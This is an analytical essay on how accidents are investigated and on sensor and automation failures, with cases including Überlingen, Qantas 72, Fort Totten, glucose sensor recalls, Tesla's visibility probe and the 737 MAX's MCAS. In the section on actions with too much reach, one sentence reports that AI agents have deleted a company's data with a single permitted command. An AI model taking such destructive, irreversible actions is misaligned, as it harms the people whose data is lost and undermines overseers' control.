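The *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed from US military aviation accidents, turns Reason's idea into a set of categories. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The analyst assigns each finding of an investigation to a category. The resulting codes, unlike narrative reports, can be counted across hundreds of accidents. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in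 Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) arranges the factors at Überlingen under all four levels.

Most of the facts fit HFACS easily. The controller's late recognition of the conflict is an unsafe act, the missing phone lines are a precondition, and the tolerated rest periods belong under supervision. The Tupolev's descent is harder to classify because HFACS separates errors from violations. The crew followed the clauses in their manual that put the controller first, but broke the one that prohibited flying against TCAS. An analyst can defend either code, though neither records that the rules conflicted. ICAO's rules are also hard to place because the original scheme stops at the level of the organisation. Some later versions add a level for regulators and other outside influences.

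An *AcciMap*, based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, keeps the layers but adds arrows between them. The analyst sorts factors into levels, from laws and regulators at the top to physical events at the bottom, and connects them using an informal counterfactual test. One path at Überlingen starts with ICAO documents that left pilots free to use their judgement about TCAS. It continues through a manufacturer's guide that called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, then the airline's manual and training, and reaches the Tupolev commander's decision to descend. Another path starts with managers who accepted single staffing at night and leads through the late order to the same cockpit.

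The map makes the origin of the conflict easy to see, which is its main advantage over HFACS, but it can be vague. Ladkin points out that a box can be as general as "poor auditing", which leaves it unclear what to fix, and that different analysts can draw different maps of the same accident. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that an AcciMap is meant to accompany a written account, which supplies the detail, and that drawing the map forces the analyst to check for connections between levels.

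### Control and everyday variation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as problems of control instead of failure. In her model, *STAMP*, an accident happens when a system does not enforce the limits that keep it safe. Each controller, whether a person or software, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Each also has a model of that process, equivalent to a state estimate, which may be wrong.

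*CAST* is the method for investigating accidents with STAMP. The analyst defines the hazard and the safety limits, draws a diagram of who controls whom, and then examines why each controller's actions seemed right at the time. Next, the analyst looks for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommends changes. Leveson identifies four ways a control action can be unsafe, and Überlingen has a plausible example of each.

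| Type of unsafe control action | Example at Überlingen |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | For more than four and a half minutes after the Tupolev called in, the controller gave neither crew an order to change height |
| Wrongly given | At 21:35:03 he told the Tupolev to descend, seven seconds after TCAS had commanded it to climb |
| Badly timed | His first order came a minute after the last moment for a normal descent |
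| Wrong duration | The Tupolev's crew kept descending past 35,000 feet, the height they had been told to take |

The controller's two orders were essentially the same, but they appear in separate rows because the situation had changed between them. The categories therefore classify an action by its circumstances, not by its wording. Leveson treats a correct command that nobody carries out as a separate problem, and the TCAS command to climb is an example. Designers use the same four categories in a related method, called STPA, to look for hazards in advance.

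CAST deals with conflicting authority more directly than the other methods, because its diagram would show two controllers, TCAS and the human controller in Zurich, giving vertical commands to one aircraft with no link between them. The Zurich controller depended on a radio report to learn that TCAS had issued a command. The Boeing's crew made that report 23 seconds after the command, and he did not hear it. His radar picture took 12 seconds to refresh, and he had turned back to the Airbus before the radar showed the Boeing's descent. The BFU later recommended that TCAS send its commands to controllers automatically.

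Ladkin also compares what each party believed, and concludes that the controller and the two crews had three incompatible pictures of the situation. The controller had described traffic at the Tupolev's two o'clock, to its right, when the Boeing was at ten o'clock, to its left. Ladkin infers that the Tupolev's commander believed there was a third aircraft that TCAS could not detect. This inference goes further than the evidence. The BFU says only that the message temporarily unsettled the crew. When the commander asked where the traffic was, the copilot replied that it was on the left, so at least one of them connected the message with the Boeing.

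CAST is difficult to use mainly because it needs so much information. An investigator may have no evidence about what a manager or regulator believed years earlier. The analyst must also judge where to draw the boundary of the diagram. The designers of TCAS regarded controllers as outside the system once it had issued a command, but the Tupolev's crew were still listening to one. An analyst who accepted the designers' boundary would miss the conflict between the controller's instruction and the TCAS command.

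Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is based on the idea that accidents and successes come from the same ordinary adjustments. The analyst lists the functions that people and machines perform and describes up to six aspects of each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits. The output of one function may be the input or resource of another. The analyst then considers how each function varies in normal work and how small variations can reinforce one another.

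One function at Überlingen was keeping the aircraft apart, which needed the controller's attention and had a time limit of 21:33:49. Another was arranging the Airbus's arrival, which needed a telephone. Clancey and colleagues calculate that, over seven and a half minutes, the controller spent 56 seconds on the phone trying to reach Friedrichshafen. Each attempt, though brief, took attention away from the other aircraft. The controller's order to the Tupolev was delayed until it coincided with the TCAS command, so the function of flying the Tupolev had two contradictory controls.

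A computer simulation by Clancey and colleagues supports FRAM's emphasis on timing, although it did not use FRAM. They modelled the people, aircraft and equipment, and charted ten runs with varied timings. In one run, the controller intervened early enough for TCAS to detect that the Tupolev was already descending and issue a climb instruction to the Boeing. In another, the Tupolev's crew ignored TCAS and descended only when the controller spoke, and the aircraft passed more than 600 feet apart. A third run closely resembled the real event and ended in a collision. The modellers assumed the timings, so the runs do not give the probability of a collision, but they suggest that the same mistakes would often have been harmless a few seconds earlier or later.

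FRAM is good for explaining why a practice that had caused no disaster for years could suddenly contribute to one, but it gives the analyst no firm test of which variations mattered. Hollnagel replies that the method is for understanding how work is done, and that the analyst should use this understanding to dampen variation instead of looking for a cause to remove.

### Do analysts agree?

Two trained people who use a reliable method on the same evidence should reach similar results. Researchers have studied reliability most often for HFACS, because its codes are easy to compare.

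Li and Harris (2005) applied it to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Two coders agreed on between 72% and 96% of accidents, depending on the category. These percentages look better than they are, because two people who rarely use a category will usually agree that it is absent. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

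If two coders each assign a category to 10% of accidents, they will agree by chance 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across the HFACS categories, Li and Harris found kappas from 0.44 (moderate) to 0.83 (very good).

Olsen and Shorrock (2010) had worse results with an Australian military version of HFACS at an air traffic control unit. In one study, many controllers coded the same two incident reports. Another compared one person's codes with the original analysts' codes, and in a third, four people recoded incidents they had coded months before. Agreement was low in all three, even on broad categories. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable reliability in most of them, with better results when coders had more training and kept to the original categories.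 Two of these reviewers created HFACS, but their explanation for the differences in reliability is reasonable, since the Australian version had many more detailed codes.

Fewer studies compare different methods. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) had three analysts apply AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to a flood in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge that killed six students and their teacher. The outputs differed considerably. Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared AcciMap, STAMP and a method based on the Swiss cheese model, using the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model could still support analysis of the whole system, contrary to claims that newer methods had made it obsolete. Each study covers one accident, and no independent list of its true causes exists, so neither can show which method is most accurate.

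Experts also disagreed about Überlingen. Clancey and colleagues record that Bahrain, Russia and Switzerland published positions that differed from the official findings. These states had interests at stake, but the independent reviewers also disagreed with one another.

### Hindsight, stopping points and the single cause

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was easy to foresee. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers to judge whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Only 24% of those deciding in advance thought it should. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not having paid.

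When the controller's colleague at Überlingen left, neither man knew about the delayed Airbus, and the controller did not realise that the visual warning was off. The BFU found his decision not to call his colleague back understandable, although an analyst may think here too that he should obviously have done so.

Investigators who use CAST try to limit hindsight by asking why each action made sense to the person at the time. Ladkin does this formally by listing only the information that the Tupolev's commander had received or could infer from it, and showing that a rational person might have chosen to descend. He stresses that he is not claiming the commander actually reasoned this way. These methods help, but knowing the outcome still influences which facts an investigator collects. The counterfactual test is partly protected from hindsight because whether an earlier order would have prevented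 the collision is a separate question from whether the controller should have known to give it.

An analyst must also decide how far back to go. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, re-examined the official findings for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. He used charts of events and causal factors, which add the conditions behind each event to a timeline. The official timeline of events in the cockpits began at 21:21:50. Johnson started at 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, but later judged that this was still too late, because managers had planned the technical work before then.

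Johnson's review shows what investigators can miss when they stop an analysis early. He matched the BFU's 19 recommendations with its five causes and found two that addressed none of the causes. One concerned the planning of maintenance and the other backup telephones. The investigators had evidently recognised both problems without tracing them back to a cause. Johnson also found little in the report about how the company should have assessed the risks of the maintenance work before it began.

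TCAS can reverse its commands if the first ones are not working, but it did not do so at Überlingen. The BFU explained that the conditions for a reversal were not met. Ladkin went further and argued that the conditions must be faulty, because the aircraft had stayed on a collision course while descending together. Eurocontrol's simulations support his argument. With a modification that engineers had developed before the accident, TCAS would have issued a reversal that could have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

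No method has a natural point at which to stop looking for earlier causes. Why-Because Analysis at least requires investigators to state a stopping rule, and Ladkin defines a *root cause* as a necessary factor with no earlier factor behind it under that rule, so a different rule produces different root causes. Many investigators stop when they reach something an organisation can change. This is practical, but it favours familiar repairs over difficult ones.

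Searching for one root cause makes more sense in a factory, where a single faulty machine may account for most of the defective products. Clancey and colleagues call it fruitless to assign a single cause to the Überlingen collision, and the evidence supports them, since removing any of several factors would probably have prevented it. Choosing one cause also means choosing whom to blame. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the air traffic company's managers.

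Listing several causes does not settle whether TCAS or the controller should have priority. In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them, unless it was too dangerous to comply. Ladkin objected that researchers had proved the TCAS logic correct for two aircraft but not for three. *Aerial Collision Avoidance* (Ladkin, 2012) reports that Peter Brooker, a former chief scientist at Britain's air traffic service, thought Ladkin's call to verify the logic was unwise. Ladkin was right to want the three-aircraft case checked, but the missing proof is a weak reason to leave the choice to each crew. TCAS gives the two crews commands designed to work together, and neither crew can know in time whether the other will obey. Under ICAO's current rules, pilots are to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

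## When the system's picture of the world is wrong

At Überlingen, TCAS tracked both aircraft well enough to issue commands that would have separated them. In other accidents, the system's state estimate is wrong, so every later step can work as designed and still cause harm.

A state estimate can go wrong in four main ways. The system may accept a false value, such as a blood sugar reading that is much too low. It may miss a real object, such as a stopped train. It may treat the absence of a signal as safety, as a householder does when a smoke alarm with a flat battery stays quiet. Or it may go blind without registering the fact, and so report an empty road when its cameras pick up only glare. One accident can involve several of these failures, but they need different remedies. A filter can remove a false value, for instance, but it cannot restore a car that the cameras never picked up.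 (Software can also detect an object and misjudge what it is, as a test car's did before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.)

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Many people who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

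The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to a faulty data unit and a gap in the software that filtered the unit's readings. The aircraft had three such units, which supplied its computers with airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down to prevent a stall.

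Two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 began sending spikes, brief wrong values scattered among correct ones. In many cases it had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It marked the false angles as valid, and the flight computers then handled them as follows:

1. They compared the three units' angles 25 times a second. Normally they used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the median of the three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
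3. If a unit stayed out of line for more than one second, they rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took the current average of units 1 and 2 without first comparing it with the median.

The gap was in the last step. A spike shorter than a second would start the hold without getting the unit rejected. If another spike was present exactly when the hold ended, the computers accepted it. Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulation with these values:

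| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds later | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| Second spike ends, 0.4 seconds after that | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

At 26° the computers applied two protections at once. Together these moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10°, which was close to the most the computers could command. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the computers would have switched off one of the protections.

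Airbus introduced the gap while fixing an earlier problem. It had first used the filter from its smaller A320. In December 1991, on a test flight of an A340, the A330's sister aircraft, the two sensors on one side were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second hold.

Airbus's safety analysts foresaw a nose-down command that pilots could not counteract. But they found only one way it could happen, which was for two units to give false angles at once, and they estimated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They relied partly on the unit manufacturer's list of possible failures, which did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Its tests concentrated on failures that engineers had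 already thought of, and nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped. The same unit had sent spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, and the 2008 accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the gap by working through every type of input in each mode of the filter, especially at the switch between modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight control system but was reasonable for a small redesign.

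Airbus has since removed the hold. Investigators never established what set off the spikes. They considered a software bug and interference from a nearby naval transmitter unlikely, but could not tell whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

### Glucose sensors that read too low

The Qantas aircraft had two working units to compare with the faulty one. A person with diabetes usually wears one glucose sensor and uses its readings to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take to lower their blood sugar.

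On 24 November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the recall in its most serious class. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault (FDA, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*). In mid-November the count had been 736 injuries and the same seven deaths (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*). About 3 million of the sensors had gone to the United States, but all the deaths occurred elsewhere. Abbott told HealthDay that about 60 of the injuries reported by then were in the United States (*Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*).

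"Associated" does not mean "caused". People with diabetes can become seriously ill while wearing a working sensor, and the FDA's notice does not describe the individual cases.

The harm builds as the person treats a false reading. Suppose a person's blood sugar is 250 milligrams per decilitre, which is high, but the sensor shows 65, which is low. Someone who sees 65 would sensibly eat something sugary and delay insulin, and both push the true level higher. If the sensor still reads low an hour later, the person may do the same again. Over many hours, too little insulin can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Some people connect their sensor to a device that delivers insulin, and if that device cuts the dose whenever the reading is low, it could wrongly reduce insulin without anyone deciding to do so.

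The FDA tells patients to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading does not match their symptoms or expectations. This is good advice, but low readings are ordinary for someone with diabetes, so a false one may not arouse suspicion.

The manufacturer also can't make the sensor safer by having it err in one direction. In 2024 Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors for reading too high, according to Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024). A person who takes insulin for a false high can lose consciousness or die, although that recall involved only two reported injuries and no deaths.

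### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

If railway engineers are unsure whether a stretch of track is empty, it is safer to have the signalling system treat it as occupied and stop the trains. Washington's Metrorail followed this principle, but on 22 June 2009 one of its trains ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

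Metrorail divides its track into blocks, each with a *track circuit* to detect trains. As the NTSB explains, a transmitter sends a signal into the rails at one end of the block and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the signal arrives, the system records the block as vacant. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal, so too little reaches the receiver and the system records the block as occupied. Because the system treats a missing signal as a sign of danger, it also records the block as occupied when the transmitter fails.

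This design can still miss a train if the receiver gets a false signal, as happened at Fort Totten. An amplifier in the transmitter was producing stray pulses. These leaked into the receiver through the equipment rack that the transmitter and receiver shared, without passing through the rails, and the receiver treated them as the real signal.

Five days before the collision, a crew had replaced a part that connects the circuit to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. In later tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55% power but detected them at 30% and 60%. The board concluded that the circuit had wrongly shown the block as vacant ever since the change, according to a copy of its findings in the railway forum thread *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*. On the usual timetable, more than 800 trains would have crossed the block between the Thursday and the Sunday alone.

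Those trains probably escaped because, at normal speed, they rolled clear of the 738-foot block before stopping and picked up speed commands again. Metrorail's automatic control sends these commands only to blocks that it records as occupied, and a train that receives none brakes to a stop as a safety measure. Train 214 was moving slowly behind another train, so it stopped inside the block. Its six cars were about 450 feet long in total, so the whole train fit there and the system could not detect it.

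Train 112 was following train 214 under automatic control. At 4:56:41 p.m. its speed command fell from 55 mph to zero, presumably because the system could still detect train 214. After 39 seconds the command returned to 55 mph. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but too late to prevent the collision, which cut the power 48 seconds after the command had returned. An NTSB letter notes that the system should have been sending both trains speed commands that kept them apart.

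The speed calculation used only the current state of each block, so it treated a block with no report of a train as clear, even if a train had just entered it and had not come out. The control centre's software did follow trains from block to block and could raise an alarm when one seemed to disappear. But it produced about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus 5,000 for blocks that wrongly appeared occupied, or roughly one alarm every 75 seconds. Managers had classed these alarms as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. If every trace of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software removed it from the screen without an alarm. This was usually correct, because the software created and deleted more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week.

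Maintenance could also have caught the fault. Technicians test a circuit by laying a conductor across the rails to imitate an axle. The routine test required this at only one position, near the transmitter. After the accident, the circuit detected a conductor there but missed one in the middle of the block. Metrorail had developed a better test after two near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it. The leader of the crew that did the work at Fort Totten said the crew had tested three positions and the circuit had passed each time. Her account is hard to reconcile with the board's conclusion that the fault began when the crew raised the power.

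### Cameras in glare and fog

Metrorail's track circuit produced a definite but wrong reading, whereas a camera in fog may produce no useful image. The danger then depends on whether the software detects the loss of visibility. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software involved in the Katy case, does so.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. At the same time it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this system rather than the cameras, since thick fog or low sun will impair any camera. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software often fails to detect the problem or warns the driver too late.

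NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system in October 2024 after four crashes. When it moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reported that the agency was checking whether six other crashes were related.

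The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The Associated Press reported in July that the analysis could lead to a recall. NHTSA was still collecting evidence that month and had not determined that there was a defect.

Nobody has published how often the software drives in fog or glare, so it is hard to judge whether nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a small number. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Software that fails to recognise fog will also not record that fog was present, so a search of its logs for foggy crashes could miss the most relevant ones.

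Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare, but in March the agency did not know which cars had it.

In a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. Tesla can answer the last question only by comparing the software's output with an independent record of the weather and light, because the software cannot list what it fails to detect.

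The driver is responsible for the car and can see the fog, but cannot see how well the cameras are working in it. If the car keeps steering smoothly and shows no warning, the driver has some reason to think they are working well.

### Three sensors and a vote

The usual defence against a false reading is to install several sensors and compare them. With three, a computer can use the median. If the units on the Qantas aircraft read 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3°, the median is 2.3° and the spike has no effect. Airbus used the median for most measurements but not for angle of attack, because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. (In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor, so there was no vote at all.)

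Voting works very well if failures are independent. Suppose each sensor has a probability p of failing during a flight. The probability that two or more of the three fail is

P = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.0001 (1 in 10,000), then P is about 0.00000003 (3 in 100 million). Three ordinary sensors therefore seem more than 3,000 times as reliable as one.

Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three together, such as ice or an error in software that they share. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The probability becomes

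P ≈ 0.01 × 0.0001 + 3 × (0.99 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.00000103

This is about 1 in a million, more than 30 times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for about 97% of it. Adding more sensors of the same type barely helps. With five sensors, the chance that a majority fail independently is about 1 in 100 billion, but the shared cause still disables all five about once in a million flights.

The calculation counts any two failures as a failure of the vote, but the median stays correct if two broken sensors err in opposite directions. A shared cause is also worse because it tends to push the sensors in the same direction.

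Using different kinds of sensors is usually better than adding more of the same kind. The shared rack at Fort Totten let a fault in one component produce what looked like the signal the receiver was supposed to check. Metrorail later tested 1,482 circuits and found stray pulses crossing from transmitter to receiver in 82 of them, though the pulses were strong enough to need correction in only eight.

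Fog can affect all of a car's cameras at once, but radar passes through it much more easily. Defenders of camera-only driving point out that radar produces false readings of its own, and that the software then has to decide which sensor to trust. That is a real drawback, but a disagreement between radar and cameras would at least be evidence that one of them was failing. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", but the agency has not published what the document says.

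### Checking whether a reading makes sense

A computer can check even a single sensor's readings against what is physically possible. Engineers call this a *plausibility check*. The computer can test whether a value is within a possible range, could have changed so quickly, and fits other measurements.

A range check would not have stopped most of the Qantas spikes, because they fell within the permitted range. A limit on the rate of change would have been more useful, since an airliner's angle of attack does not jump by 48° in a fraction of a second. The A330's filter had such a limit but did not apply it to the first value after the hold. The ATSB also suggests comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

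These checks reject some true readings, and when faults are rare, most of what they reject may be true. Suppose 100 of 10 million readings are false. A check that catches 99% of the false readings and rejects 0.1% of the true ones will reject 99 false readings and about 10,000 true ones. Engineers can loosen the check to reject fewer true readings, but it will then miss more false ones. Extreme true readings, such as those from a real stall or a real collapse in blood sugar, are the most likely to be rejected.

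A system also needs something to replace a rejected reading. It can hold the last good value, but that value soon goes out of date. Airbus considered that the A330 could rely on an old angle for at most 1.2 seconds during a manoeuvre. The system can instead reject the sensor for the rest of the trip, but if only two sensors remain and they disagree, there is no majority. Or it can alert a person, which works only if false alarms are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

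Checks take up computing time. After the Qantas accident, the data unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, tried having the unit compare the labels and values it sent with those it should have sent. This interfered with the unit's fastest tasks, so the company instead made an existing test stricter, triggering it after two consecutive failures rather than three.

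## When an action has too much reach

The harm a false reading can do depends on the action that follows it. The Qantas passengers hit the ceiling because the flight computers could move the elevators by 10° in response to one bad value. The same bad value would have done much less harm if the computers had had less authority.

Investigators can measure a system's authority by the size, speed, number and reach of its actions, and by whether anyone can undo them. Some AI agents have deleted a company's data with a single permitted command, a large action that could not be undone. Engineers usually check the size of a single action carefully because it is easy to test, but the total is easier to miss. For example, an infusion pump that refuses any dose above 2 milligrams but has no hourly limit could give 2 milligrams every five minutes, or 24 milligrams in an hour.

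Both of the systems described below, one on an airliner and one at a trading firm, did harm in this way.

### Two and a half degrees at a time

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

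The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct this, partly so that pilots of the older model would not need simulator training. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activates only when the pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are retracted and the angle of attack is high.

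KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's report on the Lion Air crash, describes the design in detail. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air flight it used the left sensor, which an engineer had installed the day before the crash. That sensor read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. On flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° within a second, while the right sensor never showed more than 15.3°, according to the Ethiopian accident bureau's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

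Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, falling to 0.65° at high speed. The stabiliser can move only 4.2° nose-down from its central position. With the limit at 2.5°, MCAS could reach that stop in two uncorrected activations instead of seven. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration's flight-test staff about the change but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known.

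MCAS was likely to activate repeatedly because of how it reset. Pilots could stop or reverse it with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the angle reading was still too high five seconds later, it could move the stabiliser another 2.5° from wherever the pilots had left it. If the pilots never used the switches, MCAS would activate only once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft back completely, but even a brief press of the switches allowed another full activation.

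Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing designed MCAS to override that interlock because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

In the last six or seven minutes of the Lion Air flight, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands from MCAS, each within its limit, and 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, with 0 at full nose-down, and the captain mostly kept it above 5. About a minute before the end, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer's inputs were shorter than the MCAS commands, so the position crept down towards 0. At about 1.5 units, the aircraft began to descend rapidly. The pilots were eventually pulling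 with 103 pounds of force, although the regulations allow a design to require no more than 75 pounds for a short time.

### Pilots as the missing limit

Boeing's hazard assessment relied on the pilots to limit the total stabiliser movement. It assumed that they would notice an unwanted movement, respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then use trim to relieve the force on it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to correct each in full.

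On this reasoning, Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", meaning it could add to the crew's workload or reduce their control. Only the two more severe classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required a fault tree or a detailed study of component failures.

The simulator tests did little to check the assumption. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without the false sensor reading that might cause the movement in flight, so the test crews did not face the reading's other effects. On the Lion Air flight, those effects included a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and speeds and altitudes that differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing said it had evaluated the larger movement at low speed and rated it minor, but the KNKT concluded that the simulator tests had never included the full 2.5°.

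Real crews reacted differently. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been running for about ten seconds. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, another crew went through 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before cutting power to the stabiliser motor, and landed safely. Neither crew had read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. Boeing had some warning that pilots might react slowly. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

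The "major" rating also made it acceptable to use one sensor. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one only once in 10 million. The KNKT estimated that the MAX's sensors failed about once in a million hours, which is rare enough for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing reported 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off, mostly due to sensor failures, in more than 240 million hours on all 737s, or about one in 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure. The failure rate alone doesn't settle whether one sensor was enough. The design was unacceptable because one failure could lead to the loss of the aircraft, an outcome that engineers are expected to keep below about one in a billion hours.

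### The dispute over flight 302

MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight. The first activation lasted nine seconds and left the stabiliser at 2.1 units, and the captain had to pull with more than 90 pounds of force. The second came five seconds after he stopped trimming. The third command did not move the stabiliser, presumably because the crew had cut the motor's power, as Boeing had instructed after the Lion Air crash. Almost three minutes later the power was evidently back on, and a fourth activation moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived.

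The EAIB's probable cause, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, is the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and their "unrecoverable" activation. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but disputed the word "unrecoverable", arguing that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The EAIB blamed the sensor problem on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane. The EAIB left the NTSB's comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

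France's accident bureau, the BEA, which read out the flight recorders, is closer to the American view. The heading of its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists damage to a sensor and inappropriate crew actions before it mentions MCAS. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said the Ethiopian investigators should have explored more fully why the crew failed to act effectively.

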